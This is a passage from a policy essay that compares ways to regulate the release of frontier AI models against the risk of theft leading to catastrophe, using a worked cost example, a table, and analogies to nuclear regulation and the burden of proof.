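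Mowshowitz replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. The example gives this some support. If a six-month delay cost $3 billion, a 30-day block would cost about $500 million, and a simple cost-benefit balance would justify it if it removed about a 6-in-a-billion chance of extinction. That calculation leaves out the chance that officials would threaten a block to punish a company they disliked. Having the block expire unless a court renewed it would partly address this, though a government could still do considerable damage in 30 days.

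### A limit on a risk that nobody can measure

The example has so far assumed that one theft in a million would end in extinction. The table shows what happens if that estimate is a hundred times lower or higher. It assumes that the nuclear-style regulator accepts a 1-in-100-million chance of extinction and that all other figures stay the same.

| Thefts that end in extinction | Fixed limit, with balancing below it | Average of the best five | Rising factor | Rule with public exemptions |
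|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Release now | Delay | Release now | Delay unless exempt |
| 1 in a million | Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay unless exempt |
| 1 in 10,000 | No release, even after six months | Delay | Delay | Delay unless exempt |

Results under the fixed limit vary most with the estimate. At the lowest estimate, the risk would stay within the limit even if theft were certain. The extra protection would be worth only $8 million, so the regulator could not justify it by balancing either. At the highest estimate, the developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to 0.01%, but the protection that takes six months to install would reduce it only to 1%. The developer could therefore face no restriction or something close to a ban, depending on the estimate of one number that nobody can measure.

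The minimum based on rivals and the rule with public exemptions don't use the estimate, so they give the same answer whatever it is. This makes them easier to enforce, but the answer may be wrong. If one theft in 10,000 ends in extinction, a 1% chance of theft still leaves a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. If the true figure is one in 100 million, the developer has spent $3 billion on safety worth $8 million.

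A regulator could test part of the estimate by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal a model. If about 300 independent attempts all failed, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. This would be expensive, and the hired attackers might be much less capable than a foreign intelligence agency, but it would produce evidence. The chance that a thief would then cause extinction is much harder to study. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people give them.

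This is a good reason to write the binding limit in terms of the protection a developer must have. The NRC similarly decides which safety features adequate protection requires, then checks whether a plant has them. The regulator still needs an estimate of catastrophe to choose the features, but developers cannot reopen it before every release. If the regulator chooses badly, however, every developer will have the same inadequate protection. The limit therefore has to be easy to tighten when new evidence arrives, which is the stage at which the NRC wanted to consider cost again.

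Even a long record of equipment failures does not end disputes about calculated accident probabilities. In 1987 the Union of Concerned Scientists also argued that the NRC's rule encouraged too much reliance on such calculations. The D.C. Circuit did not decide that point because it had already rejected the rule.

When nobody can show whether a model is above or below the limit, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A nuclear operator cannot start a reactor until the regulator has found that it will be safe enough. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the developer can release the model unless the government proves that it is dangerous. With the same limit and the same evidence, the nuclear procedure could therefore block a model that the draft bill would allow.

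Putting the whole burden of proof on developers would be close to a ban, because no developer can prove how often a stolen model would lead to extinction. A law could require developers to prove what they can test, such as resistance to theft, and have a public body choose a figure for what they can't. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set limits on AI risk. If the regulator published its figure and reasons, outside experts could challenge them before the next model was ready.
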